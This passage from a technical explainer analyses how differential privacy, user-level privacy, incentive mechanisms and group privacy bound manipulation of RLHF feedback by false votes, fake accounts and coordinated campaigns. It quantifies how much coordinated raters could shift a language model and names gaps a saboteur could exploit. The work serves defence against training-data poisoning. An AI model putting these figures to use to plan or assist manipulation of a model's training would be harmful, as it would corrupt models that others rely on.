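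$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)} + T\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

With ε = 0.01, T = 1,000 and δ = 10^-6, the first term is 1.66 and the second is 0.10, for a total of about 1.76. Together, the rater's 1,000 votes can then multiply the chance of an outcome by at most 5.8, apart from the added δ.

The total is lower because the rounds partly cancel out. The policy that training happens to produce in a given round may be slightly more or slightly less likely with the false vote than without it. The probability is very unlikely to change by a full factor of e^ε in the same direction every time, so the total grows roughly like √T at first. The table uses ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^-6, and its last column applies whichever rule gives the lower total.

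| Rounds | Total ε, basic rule | Total ε, advanced rule | Highest possible chance of an outcome that started at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.76 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.26 | no limit |

A developer can also work backwards from a target total to the ε for each round. To keep the total at 0.1 over 1,000 rounds, ε must be 0.0001 per round under the basic rule, or about 0.0006 under the advanced one.

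Training on a random sample of the votes also limits each vote's influence, even without noise. Pai and colleagues note that using k out of n records gives differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = k/n. With a 1% sample, one vote can change the chance of any outcome by at most one percentage point. But δ adds up across rounds. After 100 rounds it reaches 1, and the composition rule no longer gives any guarantee for a rater who votes every time.

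### Counting all of one person's records together

*User-level differential privacy* treats everything one user contributes as a single unit. The definition is the same as for single records, except that the datasets D and D′ may differ in all of one user's records. At ε = 0.1, it limits the combined effect of a user's 100 votes as tightly as ordinary differential privacy limits the effect of one vote.

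The simplest way to keep a total privacy guarantee of ε for each user is to divide ε by the number of records per user, m. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that this works badly with randomised response. If each user supplies 50 labels and the target is ε = 3, each label gets an ε of only 0.06, so the randomiser sends the true label only 51.5% of the time. Correcting for the flipped labels multiplies the error by a factor roughly proportional to m, while the extra labels divide it only by about √m. For a fixed number of users, the bound on the error therefore grows with the number of labels per user, and roughly doubles when that number quadruples.

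Zhang and colleagues propose a method called AUP-RLHF, which trains the reward model as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of users and average the gradients of each user's records, so that each user contributes one gradient.
2. Check, with some added noise, whether at least about 80% of the pairs of users have gradients within a set distance of each other. If not, stop training.
3. Drop any user whose gradient is close to those of fewer than half the batch. Keep any user whose gradient is close to those of at least two thirds, and decide at random in between.
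4. Average the remaining gradients, add noise in proportion to the set distance, and update the model.

Honest users' averages should lie close together if everyone has similar preferences. Averaging 100 comparisons cuts the random variation to about a tenth of that in a single comparison, so the developer can set a smaller distance and add less noise. With ordinary clipping, the developer adds noise in proportion to a fixed limit, however close the averages are.

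Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with two tasks, writing film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. The review task used 10 records from each of 2,500 users, and the summary task used 50 from each of 1,800. The method beat three other user-level methods on both tasks. For Gemma at ε = 8, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of the model before feedback training 63% of the time. At ε = 3 this fell to 39%, and every private method scored below 50%, so by this measure feedback training had made the summaries worse.

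They also report how much noise each method added on the Reddit task. The comparison method here also averages each user's gradients, but clips them at a fixed length.

| | AUP-RLHF, 5 records per user | AUP-RLHF, 50 records per user | Fixed clipping, 5 records per user | Fixed clipping, 50 records per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.37 | 2.43 | 1.10 | 2.40 |
| ε = 3 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 1.18 |
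| ε = 8 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Because the total number of records is fixed, more records per user means fewer users, and hiding each user's data then takes more noise. Zhang and colleagues write that their method always adds less noise than fixed clipping, but in their figures the advantage disappears at ε = 1 with 50 records per user.

The experiments do not include a version with record-level privacy, so the cost of protecting whole users has to come from the theory. With n users, m comparisons each and d features, the error that privacy adds to the estimated reward is at most of order

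$$\frac{d\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{m}\,n\,\varepsilon}$$

ignoring logarithms and assuming that the comparisons cover the features evenly. If the total number of comparisons stays fixed, this is √m times the error with one comparison per user. For 50 comparisons per user, it is about seven times as large. Dividing ε by 50 in the same formula would make it 50 times as large. The paper's lower bound for any user-level method also rises by √m, so a developer cannot avoid the increase altogether.

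AUP-RLHF has several limitations as a defense against manipulators. It protects only labels, so it does not cover a chatbot user's choice of prompts. The analysis assumes that all users share the same underlying preferences, and the filter may remove honest people whose preferences are unusual. If about 11% of a batch had gradients far from everyone else's, the check on pairs would usually fail and training would stop, which a saboteur might want. The tested values of ε are also too high to restrain one determined user, who could multiply the chance of an outcome by 20 at ε = 3 and by nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

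### When honest users react to the policy

A false vote can have effects long after the developer has used it, because honest users react to the policy it helped to train. In the earlier toy example with echoing users, this feedback loop quadrupled the bias from a persistent attacker.

Differential privacy already accounts for such reactions if honest users learn about the false vote only through private outputs. Suppose the developer uses the false vote once, to train the first policy at ε = 0.01. Everything afterwards, including later honest votes and the policies trained on them, depends on the false vote only through that first policy. Further processing of a private result does not weaken its guarantee, so the false vote can multiply the probability of any outcome in any round by at most e^0.01.

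*Adaptive composition* extends this to a rater who votes in many rounds. Pai and colleagues explain that the composition rules still hold when each round's method depends on the results of earlier rounds. This dependence includes honest users' reactions, so the totals in the first table still apply to a manipulator who watches each policy before voting again. Bose and colleagues' certificate, by contrast, can be wrong when honest data depend on the policy.

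The guarantee covers only the difference between a run with the false votes and one without them, so both runs can still drift. If users strongly echo the policy, they can also amplify the random noise the developer adds for privacy.

A continually updated system has to meet several conditions for this reasoning to hold:

- Later raters must not see earlier votes or exact tallies. (People can also influence each other outside the system, which the guarantee does not cover.)
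- The developer must train privately on everything carried into the next round, or count its use again. This includes stored votes, reward models and the optimiser's running averages.
- Choices that the developer makes by looking at votes, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4o trial, also count, because they could reveal information even if the training itself were private.
- The developer must draw fresh noise each round, or prove that the whole sequence is private when rounds share noise.
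- The total for each person needs a limit, which the developer can enforce by restricting how often that person's feedback enters training.

Under these conditions, if a developer used each person's feedback in at most ten rounds, with a user-level guarantee of ε = 0.01 in each, no one's total ε would exceed 0.1, even if the system ran for 10,000 rounds.

### Patient bidders in repeated auctions

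A person whose influence is limited may still gain by lying. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem most fully in repeated auctions, where a bidder may give something up today to get lower prices later.

*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) starts with a seller who offers one copy of a good each day. The seller charges 0.5 on the first day, and afterwards charges whatever fixed price would have earned the most from past bids. A buyer who values the good at 0.8 and bids 0.8 gets it for 0.5, but the seller then charges 0.8 on the second day. If the buyer bids 0.5 instead, they still get the good and the price stays at 0.5. A buyer who finds today's price too high can bid almost nothing to lower later prices, since they weren't going to buy today anyway. If enough buyers do this, the price may sink towards zero, even though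 no buyer can gain from a false bid within a single day's sale.

Huang and colleagues change the seller's method in two ways. One makes large lies costly. With a small probability α, the seller ignores past bids and picks a random price from a grid with steps of size α. If a buyer bids more than 2α below their true value, this price may fall between the bid and the value, and the buyer then misses a purchase that would have gained them at least α. Such a lie costs the buyer at least α³/2 in expectation.

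The other change limits how far one bid can influence later prices. The seller keeps a running total of what each possible price would have earned, adds noise, and usually charges the price with the highest noisy total. Adding separate noise to every day's total would require a lot of it, because one bid can appear in all T totals. The seller instead stores noisy sums for blocks of days. The total for the first 14 days, for example, combines the sums for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Each bid then enters only about log₂ T blocks, or roughly ten when T is 1,000, so the seller needs far less noise. (A developer who keeps old votes in the training data faces much the same problem.)

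Suppose each buyer takes part on at most τ days. One lie can then raise a buyer's future utility by less than about 2ετ. If the seller sets ε to α³/(4τ), the immediate loss from lying outweighs this gain, and every buyer's best strategy is to bid within 2α of their true value. With α = 0.1 and τ = 10, ε is 0.000025, which leaves each bid very little influence on later rounds.

### Why private prices are not enough

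Huang and colleagues explain that a pricing method that would be private if later bids were fixed may not stay private when those bids depend on earlier prices. A lie today changes tomorrow's price, which changes other people's bids, so the bids with and without the lie soon differ in many places. The privacy guarantee no longer applies because it covers only datasets that differ in one bid.

Their proof instead shows that the noisy block sums, which are the seller's entire memory of past bids, are private with respect to today's bid. Later prices depend on today's bid only through those sums, and so do other buyers' reactions, because buyers can't see the bids or results from days when they didn't take part. All later prices and reactions therefore count as further processing of a private result. For a chatbot developer, this means the guarantee must cover both the training state carried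 into the next round and the policy that users see.

With these changes, the seller earns nearly as much as someone who knew the best fixed price from the start. The shortfall over T days, called regret, is at most of order αT once T reaches order τ/α⁴, ignoring logarithms. For a fixed τ, total regret therefore grows at most like T^(3/4). The bound on average daily regret shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many days. With α = 0.1 and τ = 10, τ/α⁴ is 100,000 days, before constants and logarithms are included. The bound is of the same order when the seller learns only whether each buyer bought the good.

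Keeping the privacy guarantee over many rounds requires either that no buyer takes part in more than a small share of the rounds, or that buyers care less about the future than the present. A buyer for whom each purchase counts 10% less than the one before has about the same effect on the bound as one who takes part ten times.

### Letting people see their own results

When many people bid each day, each result has to depend on that person's own bid, because a high bid should be more likely to win. An auction can't satisfy ordinary differential privacy for the full list of winners and still do this well. Huang and colleagues therefore use *joint differential privacy*, which limits only a person's effect on everyone else's results. If D and D′ differ only in person i's report, and M_{−i} gives the results for everyone except i, the condition is

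$$P(M_{-i}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M_{-i}(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Under this condition, the other bidders learn almost nothing about your bid from their own results, so they can hardly react to it in later rounds. Your bid can still strongly affect whether you win. A chatbot that met a similar condition could adapt to each user's own ratings while those ratings barely changed the answers other users get.

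In the auction with many bidders, a lie can affect later rounds through the stored sums, today's price and the other bidders' results. Each is private at ε, so basic composition gives a total of 3ε. The seller again earns nearly as much as with the best fixed minimum price, but only in a very large market. At α = 0.1, if there are fewer copies than bidders, the theorem requires at least a million bidders a day for τ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof limits only underbidding. This is enough to protect revenue, but it does not show that bidders report their values accurately.

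### Extending the idea beyond auctions

*Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) applies a similar approach to any problem in which an organiser repeatedly picks a rule from a fixed list. One of its examples is a local government that decides each day where to put mobile libraries, based on the locations residents report.

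In each round, the organiser usually picks a rule using Hedge but, with a small probability λ, uses a punishing rule instead. Nissim and colleagues proposed a similar punishing rule for single decisions. In the library example, this rule puts the libraries in neighbouring places, so someone who lies even slightly about their location can be sent to the wrong library.

Hedge picks each rule with probability proportional to its weight. This makes each round's choice private with respect to earlier reports, with ε equal to four times the step size. Huh and Kandasamy call such a sequence *weakly private* because the guarantee covers each round separately, so someone who saw all the choices together might still learn a lot about one report. Because the requirement is weaker, the organiser can use Hedge without adding noise.

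The proof works backwards from a person's last lie. Replacing that lie with the truth costs the person at most 4ε in each later round, and they take part in at most τ rounds. It also saves them the expected penalty, which is at least λβ, where β is the smallest loss that any lie causes under the punishing rule. Honesty is therefore at least as good whenever

$$\lambda\beta \ge 4\varepsilon\tau$$

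The same argument then removes the lie before that, and so on until none are left. If the possible locations lie on a line of 10 equal steps, β is at least 0.01. With λ = 5% and τ = 10, ε can be at most 0.0000125.

When everyone else is honest, each person does best by being completely honest, whereas Huang and colleagues show only that bids stay close to true values. Regret is at most of order (ln R + 1/β)√(τT), where R is the number of rules on the list, so making the list a thousand times longer adds only about 7 to the logarithm. However, Hedge has to calculate how every rule would have performed in every past round, which is easy for 100 prices but impossible for every setting of a language model's parameters.

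Huh and Kandasamy also show that this approach fails when a buyer is extremely patient. If a single buyer attends every round and values the future as much as the present, any method that sets prices and keeps the buyer honest loses at least T/4 in the worst case.

The proof also assumes that honest people's true preferences do not depend on earlier outcomes. This is reasonable for residents who report where they live, but not for chatbot users whose preferences follow the policy's outputs. With such users, one false vote could change many honest votes, and weak privacy would no longer guarantee the limit of 4ε per round. A developer would need the stronger guarantee that Huang and colleagues use, which covers everything carried into later rounds.

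### Hidden actions and deals between raters

Repetition also lets people reward and punish one another. Results in game theory called *folk theorems* show that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. For example, firms can keep prices high if each expects the others to cut prices after any cheating.

Pai and colleagues prove an *anti-folk theorem* for games in which players see only a noisy signal of what others did. If the signal is differentially private with respect to each player's action, the others can hardly tell whether someone cheated, so they can't make their punishment depend on it. Let V be the weight of all future rounds relative to the present one, and let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In any equilibrium, no player can then gain more in the current round by switching to another action than

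$$V(\varepsilon + \delta)$$

If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, V is 9. At ε = 0.01 and a negligible δ, the threat of punishment can then deter someone from taking an immediate gain only if that gain is at most about 0.09. If each round counts 99% as much, V is 99 and the limit rises to 0.99, so the theorem rules out almost nothing.

Signals like this can arise without a designer. If players see the share of people who chose each action, plus a fixed amount of noise, ε + δ falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of players. One example from Pai and colleagues is a market where many firms see only a fluctuating price. No firm can tell whether another has secretly raised its output, so a large cartel is hard to sustain.

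Suppose members of a group have agreed to spend an hour each week promoting a false claim, but each would rather not do it. If they can see only the privately trained policy, they can't tell who did the work, so threatening to expel shirkers has little effect. Honest raters also can't use the policy to check that others are still reading the responses carefully.

The theorem is less useful against deals in which raters give up only a vote. If raters care only about the policy, private training already limits what any of them can gain from one vote to about ε, which is below V(ε + δ) whenever V is above 1, so the theorem does not rule out vote trading. A rough calculation for two raters, Anna and Ben, suggests that such deals can still easily fail if the two can't show each other how they voted. At ε = 0.01, Anna might gain up to 0.01 by breaking a deal. Doing so raises the chance that Ben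 notices and withdraws by at most about 0.01. Without his vote, she would lose at most about 0.01 per round, or 0.09 in total when V is 9. Her expected loss is therefore no more than about 0.0009, well below the 0.01 she might gain.

### What carries over to feedback training

Composition and user-level privacy apply directly to training a policy because they hold regardless of what the raters want. The reasoning about stored state also applies, and it gives developers a practical reason to limit how often each person's ratings enter training. Such a limit would enforce the condition that Huang and colleagues assume, that nobody takes part in more than a small share of rounds.

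The results about honesty are harder to apply to language models. A buyer who bids too low may fail to get the good, but a chatbot user who approves a bad answer has already received whatever help they were going to get. The developer would need another way to make users worse off for giving false ratings, and neither auction paper provides one. The personal model versions suggested earlier might do this for users who want good answers for themselves.

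The required values of ε are also extremely small. Under Cho and Sun's bound for private reward models, a developer using an ε of 0.000025 would need about 1.6 billion comparisons, ignoring constants, to keep the error added by privacy below the ordinary error. Meta's training set for its heart reactions had a million examples. A developer could choose a larger ε and accept that some patient raters might gain by lying, but these theorems would then not limit how dishonest the ratings might become.

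The anti-folk theorem assumes that people play the same game in every round. In feedback training, each update changes the responses that people judge next, and a rater's weight may depend on their earlier accuracy. Pai and colleagues do not cover games that change in this way.

None of these papers proves that honest rating is the best strategy for a patient chatbot user, or proves a limit on how much quality a language model loses when it learns from such users over many rounds. A penalty may fail to deter someone who cares only about changing the model, and then only the privacy guarantee limits their total influence.

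## When records are correlated or coordinated

Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, and user-level privacy limits the effect of everything one user submits. But feedback from several accounts often changes together. Relatives tend to agree, campaigners vote as a group, and one person may run dozens of accounts. Researchers have often claimed that differential privacy fails for such *correlated records*. The claim can mean that a published result reveals more about a person than ε implies, or that one source can change the result by more than ε implies. Most of the published argument is about what results reveal, but a developer worried about manipulation needs to know how much one source can change them.

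### What a noisy count reveals about ten relatives

Suppose a survey counts how many of 100 people have had a certain infection. The organisers make the count private in a standard way, by adding *Laplace noise* before publishing it. The noise has an average size of 1/ε, or 10 at ε = 0.1. Each extra unit of distance from the true count makes a published figure less likely by a factor of e^ε.

Ten of the 100 are relatives who live together, and either all ten have had the infection or none have. An observer knows this and that 30 of the other 90 people have had it, so the true count must be 30 or 40. Suppose the published figure is 43. That is 3 away from 40 and 13 away from 30, so this figure is e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.72, times as likely if the relatives have had the infection as if they haven't. An observer who started with even odds that a particular relative had been infected would now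 put the chance at 73%.

If the ten people's values were unrelated and the observer knew all but one of them, the two possible counts would differ by only 1. The odds could then shift by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11, which would raise a 50% chance to 52.5%.

In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that one record can hold all the evidence of a person's participation only if the records are independent. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal went further in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, writing that differential privacy "implicitly assumes" independence. Their attack on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing network, used people's friendships to infer their locations from differentially private results.

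Correlation between records can make a published result more revealing or less. Li, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Prior Knowledge and Data Correlation on Privacy Leakage*, consider two people who each have the value 0 or 1, and an observer who sees a noisy sum of the values. If the two values are always equal, the true sum is 0 or 2, and at ε = 0.1 the noisy sum can shift the observer's odds by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. If the values are always opposite, the true sum is always 1, so the noisy sum reveals nothing. In both cases, an observer who already knows one person's value can work out the other's and learns nothing from the noisy sum. An observer who knows less beforehand can therefore learn more from it.

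### Learning from a record and changing it

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019) replies that differential privacy limits a record's causal effect on the result, not its association with the result. In the paper's example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so their records tend to agree, and the result contains information about Ada from both records. But editing Ada's record doesn't change Byron's.

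Write O for the published result and D_i for person i's record. The notation do(D_i = d), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets that record to d and leaves the others alone. Differential privacy guarantees that

$$P(O=o \mid \text{do}(D_i=d)) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(O=o \mid \text{do}(D_i=d'))$$

This holds no matter how strongly the records are correlated. Tschantz and colleagues also prove the converse, that any method satisfying the inequality for every possible population is ε-differentially private.

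Without the "do", the inequality would compare cases in which person i's record happens to be d with cases in which it happens to be d′. Other people's records may differ between those cases too, so a guarantee of this kind requires the records to be independent. (An observer who already knows every other record is also limited to a factor of e^ε, because the correlations tell them nothing new.)

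In the infection survey, editing one relative's record changes the count by 1, whether or not it matches the other nine. Learning one relative's true value reveals the values of all ten, so it distinguishes between two possible counts that differ by 10.

A relative who refuses to take part gains very little privacy, because most of what the observer learns comes from other people's data. The other nine still move the count by 9, so the odds about the absent relative can shift by a factor of e^0.9, or 2.46, instead of 2.72.

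Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made a similar argument in the comments below the post by Liu and colleagues. He wrote that differential privacy conceals only data that comes from a person, not data about them. He doubted that discovering that smoking harms most people violates your privacy if researchers would discover it with or without your data. Preventing every such inference is impossible anyway. As Tschantz and colleagues recount, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that any useful result can reveal something sensitive to an observer with the right background knowledge.

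Prateek Mittal replied to McSherry that in many real datasets, relatives' genes and friends' habits reveal information about a person, and that engineers apply differential privacy to such data without asking which secrets it protects. His warning about what users may expect is fair, but it doesn't contradict the causal guarantee.

Another of Kifer and Machanavajjhala's examples gives the critics a stronger argument. Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two then connect. A method that protects only Bob's own entries treats the link between Alice and Charlie as someone else's data, even though it would not exist if Bob had not joined. The causal reply does not answer this objection, because the objection concerns an effect of Bob's decision, not just what others can infer about him.

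Tschantz and colleagues accept that such effects can exceed ε. If a scientist could change Ada's genes, the change would affect the result through both her record and Byron's, so the limit would be 2ε. Differential privacy limits the effect of a single record, but a manipulator can have a larger effect by also influencing other people's records.

### Fifty votes from one source

Suppose 600 raters prefer response a and 400 prefer response b, and the developer picks one with the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.01. Response a wins 73% of the time. If one of its supporters switches to b, its chance falls by only about 0.2 percentage points. Here are three ways in which one source could switch 50 votes:

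- One person controls 50 of the accounts that would have voted for a, and makes them all vote for b.
- An organiser recruits 50 supporters of a who are willing to vote for b.
- Someone writes a post claiming that a is dangerous, and 50 honest users believe it and change their votes.

In each case the vote becomes 550 to 450 and a's chance falls to 62%. The mechanism uses only the totals, so the result doesn't depend on who arranged the change or whether the voters were sincere.

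The general limit, called *group privacy*, applies the factor e^ε once for each changed record, as the limit on poisoning does. Fifty changes can therefore multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^(50ε), which is 1.65 at ε = 0.01. In the example, b's chance rises from 27% to 38%, a factor of 1.41. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 148, which rules out almost nothing.

More than 50 records can also change. If the author of the post changes their own vote too, the limit is e^(51ε), and it loosens further if readers pass the claim on. Under (ε,δ)-differential privacy, the added δ also grows, because each changed record multiplies the total so far by e^ε and adds another δ. With δ = 0.00001, 50 changes bring the total to about 0.00065 at ε = 0.01 and 0.014 at ε = 0.1.

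Adding noise on raters' devices would not remove the problem. Tschantz and colleagues note that randomised response limits how much a person's true answer affects the answer they send. It sets no fixed limit on the true answer's effect on the final result, because one person's true answer might also change other people's. For example, a popular post could change any number of votes before the devices add noise to them.

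### Why user-level privacy does not solve this

Maughan and Near (2022), in *Improving Utility for Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Correlated Columns using Pufferfish Privacy*, point out that the usual definition of differential privacy assumes one row of data per person. User-level privacy drops that assumption, but the developer has to know which rows come from the same person, and usually knows only which account sent them. Someone with 50 accounts therefore counts as 50 users, and the limit on the accounts' combined influence is still e^(50ε).

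Knowing exactly who owns each account would solve the fake-account problem but not the other two. The 50 campaigners are different people, each entitled to a vote. The author of the post may have no account, and even if they do, user-level privacy limits only the effect of the records they submit. Banning the author and deleting their votes would leave the other 50 changed votes in the data. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (Maßny, Bitar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with a user's right to have their data deleted, since other people's records may still reveal what the deleted record contained.

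The original guarantee covers honest users' reactions to a privately trained policy, but not their reactions to a post, which reaches them directly and without noise.

### Making ε smaller to protect against a group

The simplest fix is to divide the target ε by the size of the largest group that the developer wants to guard against. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy*, illustrate this with a traffic service that publishes how many users are at each place. Two of the users always travel together, so a change in one person's location changes the counts by twice as much, and the service needs noise with an average size of 2/ε instead of 1/ε.

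The table shows what it takes to limit a group's combined influence to a factor of e^0.1. The reward-model column gives the number of comparisons at which the error from privacy falls to the level of the ordinary error, using Cho and Sun's bound and ignoring constants.

| Largest group | ε per record | Average noise in a count | Votes needed to keep the noise to 1% of the total | Comparisons needed for a reward model |
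|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 500 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| 500 | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 25 million |

The noise in a count grows in proportion to the size of the group, but the data needed for the reward model grows with the square of that size, because the developer has to keep the group's influence below the ordinary error, which also shrinks as data accumulates. With a million comparisons, the developer could hide the influence of a group of at most about 100.

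Group privacy is the most suitable of these repairs against an unknown attacker because the developer only needs to know how large the group could be, not who belongs to it or why its members agree. However, the attacker chooses the group's size. If the developer plans for 50 accounts and the attacker uses 500, the guarantee weakens from a factor of e^0.1 to e^1.

The noise also limits honest groups as tightly as dishonest ones. Suppose only 40 people rate answers about a rare disease, and all of them report the same dangerous mistake. With noise averaging 500 votes, the developer could not detect their 40. Subjects with few raters also need the most protection from attackers, because there are fewer honest ratings to outweigh the false ones.

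According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, multiplying the noise by the number of correlated records can add far too much when the correlation is weak. Under this rule, friends who agree slightly more often than strangers would need as much noise as the same number of accounts that always vote together.

### Estimating how strongly records depend on each other

*Dependent differential privacy*, which Liu and colleagues proposed, adjusts the noise to the strength of the correlation. Its definition resembles the ordinary one, but the two datasets may differ in one record and in up to L − 1 others that change because of it. A *dependence coefficient* ρ_ij, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a change in record i carries over to record j. If record j can change the result by at most Δ_j, the average size of the noise is

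$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\max_i \sum_j \rho_{ij}\,\Delta_j$$

The sum covers record i and the records that depend on it. A record depends fully on itself, so ρ_ii = 1. In a count, each record can change the result by 1. If the coefficients between different members of a group are all equal, the average noise at ε = 0.1 is as follows.

| Coefficient between members | Group of 10 | Group of 50 | Group of 500 |
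|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 15 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 59 | 509 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |

The last row is the same as group privacy. When the coefficients are small, the privacy loss is much lower than under group privacy, but in a big group even a weak correlation adds up to a large loss.

The method requires the developer to know the coefficients. Liu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that both the database owner and the observer know them exactly. Overestimating a coefficient only adds unnecessary noise, but underestimating it breaks the guarantee. Suppose the developer estimates a coefficient of 0.1 for a group of 50 and adds noise averaging 59. If the 50 accounts belong to one person and always vote together, their votes can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^(50/59), or 2.33, instead of 1.11.

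The developer might try to learn the correlations from past votes, but a manipulator can make those votes misleading. Fifty accounts could vote independently for months, so that their history gives coefficients near zero, and then all promote the same claim. Liu and colleagues also use only correlations between pairs of records and leave joint correlations among larger groups to future work.

Maughan and Near also try to learn such correlations from the data, but their purpose is to publish the totals for each question in a long survey, such as the 72-question American National Election Studies questionnaire from 2006. Under the basic composition rule, publishing all 72 totals would take 72 times as much noise as publishing one, as if one answer could reveal all the others. Their method estimates how strongly the answers to different questions depend on each other and adds less noise when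 the correlations are weaker. On real survey data, it made the totals several times more accurate.

The improvement comes with a weaker guarantee, which protects one answer instead of everything a person submitted. A feedback system that copied this approach would limit the influence of a single vote, but not that of a rater who changed all their votes. Maughan and Near also warn that the learned model may reveal private information, and that the guarantee can fail if the model's correlations are wrong. Learning the model is slow for long surveys, so they split the questions into blocks of ten and apply the ordinary composition rule across blocks.

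### Describing the possible correlations in advance

*Pufferfish privacy*, a framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced in 2012, lets the developer state which facts to hide and which correlations to allow for. The developer lists pairs of facts that an observer should not be able to tell apart, such as "Ada has the disease" and "Ada does not have the disease". They also list the probability distributions that might have produced the data. For every listed pair s and s′ and every listed distribution θ that allows both, the method M must satisfy

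$$P(M(D) \in S \mid s, \theta) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D) \in S \mid s', \theta)$$

The distribution θ describes the correlations. In the infection survey, the list could include a distribution in which all ten relatives share the same value, and a noisy count would then need noise averaging 10/ε. If the relatives only sometimes infect each other, a method designed for that weaker correlation may need less noise.

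Some kinds of correlation are easy to cover even in a large dataset. Maßny and colleagues study people arranged in a chain, where each person's record depends directly only on those next to them. In one of their settings, a person is twice as likely to have the value 1 if their neighbour has it, but the factor falls to 1.2 for someone two places away and 1.05 for someone three places away. A method can therefore concentrate on nearby records and largely ignore the rest. The influence of a campaign doesn't weaken with distance in this way, because the organiser can contact all 50 members directly.

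Protecting one person can require hiding much of other people's data. Maßny and colleagues examine methods that erase records instead of adding noise. In an example with two people and an ε of 0.5, a method whose erasures don't depend on the records' values must always erase both records. A more flexible method can sometimes keep the second record when its value is 0, but on average it releases only 29% of the data.

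For manipulation, the developer could list "the campaign took place" and "the campaign did not take place" as the pair of facts. The guarantee would then limit the difference between the two cases to a factor of e^ε, provided the list of distributions included the way the campaign actually changed people's votes. If the developer thought a campaign would probably reach 50 people but might reach 500, they would have to add enough noise for 500.

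Without assumptions about which raters might move together, the result is useless. If all n of them might, a count needs noise with an average magnitude of n/ε, which at ε = 0.1 is ten times the total number of votes. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorem, which Machanavajjhala (2012) presents in a university lecture, shows that no method can guarantee both privacy and a useful result without assumptions about how the data arose and what the observer already knows. Here "privacy" means protection against inference, so the theorem does not contradict the causal guarantee for a single record.

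Pufferfish also measures association, while a developer may want to limit only the effects a campaign causes. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer that makes the news, and some people campaign against the model. Other users hear about the answer and change their votes for their own reasons. A comparison between cases with and without a campaign would include those changes, although the campaign did not cause them.

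Tschantz and colleagues offer a causal alternative, *bounded relative probability*, which limits how much changing any chosen cause X can affect an outcome Y:

$$P(Y=y \mid \text{do}(X=x)) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(Y=y \mid \text{do}(X=x'))$$

If X is one record and Y is the trained policy, this is ordinary differential privacy. If X is the decision to publish a post, it covers every vote the post changes. The developer still has to know how many people the post could persuade. Tschantz and colleagues concede that social processes are hard to model accurately and suggest using several models or deliberately overestimating the effects.

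Choosing the cause also avoids double counting. Ada's genes can affect the result by 2ε and Byron's by ε, so adding the two effects gives 3ε. But changing both people's genes at once changes only two records, so the joint limit is 2ε. Tschantz and colleagues prefer the larger total when two people each suffer a loss of privacy. For a campaign, the joint limit is more useful, since an organiser who controls 50 votes can change only 50 records.

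### Linking and verifying accounts

A developer who can tell that 50 accounts belong to the same person can treat them as one user, without adding the noise needed for a group of 50. If the developer links all 50 accounts, user-level privacy limits their combined effect to a factor of e^ε. If the developer links only 45, the person counts as six users, one for the linked accounts and five for the rest. At ε = 0.1, the limit is a factor of 1.11 with all the accounts linked, 1.82 with 45 linked and 148 with none linked.

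Linking accounts can also be unfair to honest people. Fifty students may share an internet connection, use the same kind of laptop and rate similar homework answers. If the developer mistakes them for one person, the whole group gets only one person's influence. Matching accounts by their votes is especially risky, because honest raters often agree and a careful attacker can make fake accounts disagree on unimportant questions.

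Verification makes extra accounts more expensive. If a verified account costs an attacker $5 and the developer expects the attacker to spend at most $1,000, the developer should plan for 200 accounts. Group privacy for 200 accounts at a target of ε = 0.1 then requires an ε of 0.0005 per account. Stricter checks would raise the price and allow a larger ε per account, but would exclude people who lack the required documents or don't want to identify themselves. The developer would also have to store identity records, which creates a privacy risk that noise in the trained policy doesn't reduce.

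Neither linking nor verification limits the influence of 50 real campaigners or 50 honest readers of a misleading post. A developer could reduce the influence of such small groups by inviting raters at random instead of accepting every vote. If a service with a million accounts invited 10,000 of them to rate a set of responses, a group of 50 would receive an average of 0.5 invitations, and the chance that three or more members were invited would be about 1.4%. The same odds apply to 50 fake accounts, although an attacker could improve them by creating more accounts.

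Inviting voters at random leaves the developer with far fewer votes, especially on subjects that few users know about. It also does little against a post that reaches a large part of the user base. If the post changes the minds of 5% of all users, it will change about 5% of the votes in the sample.
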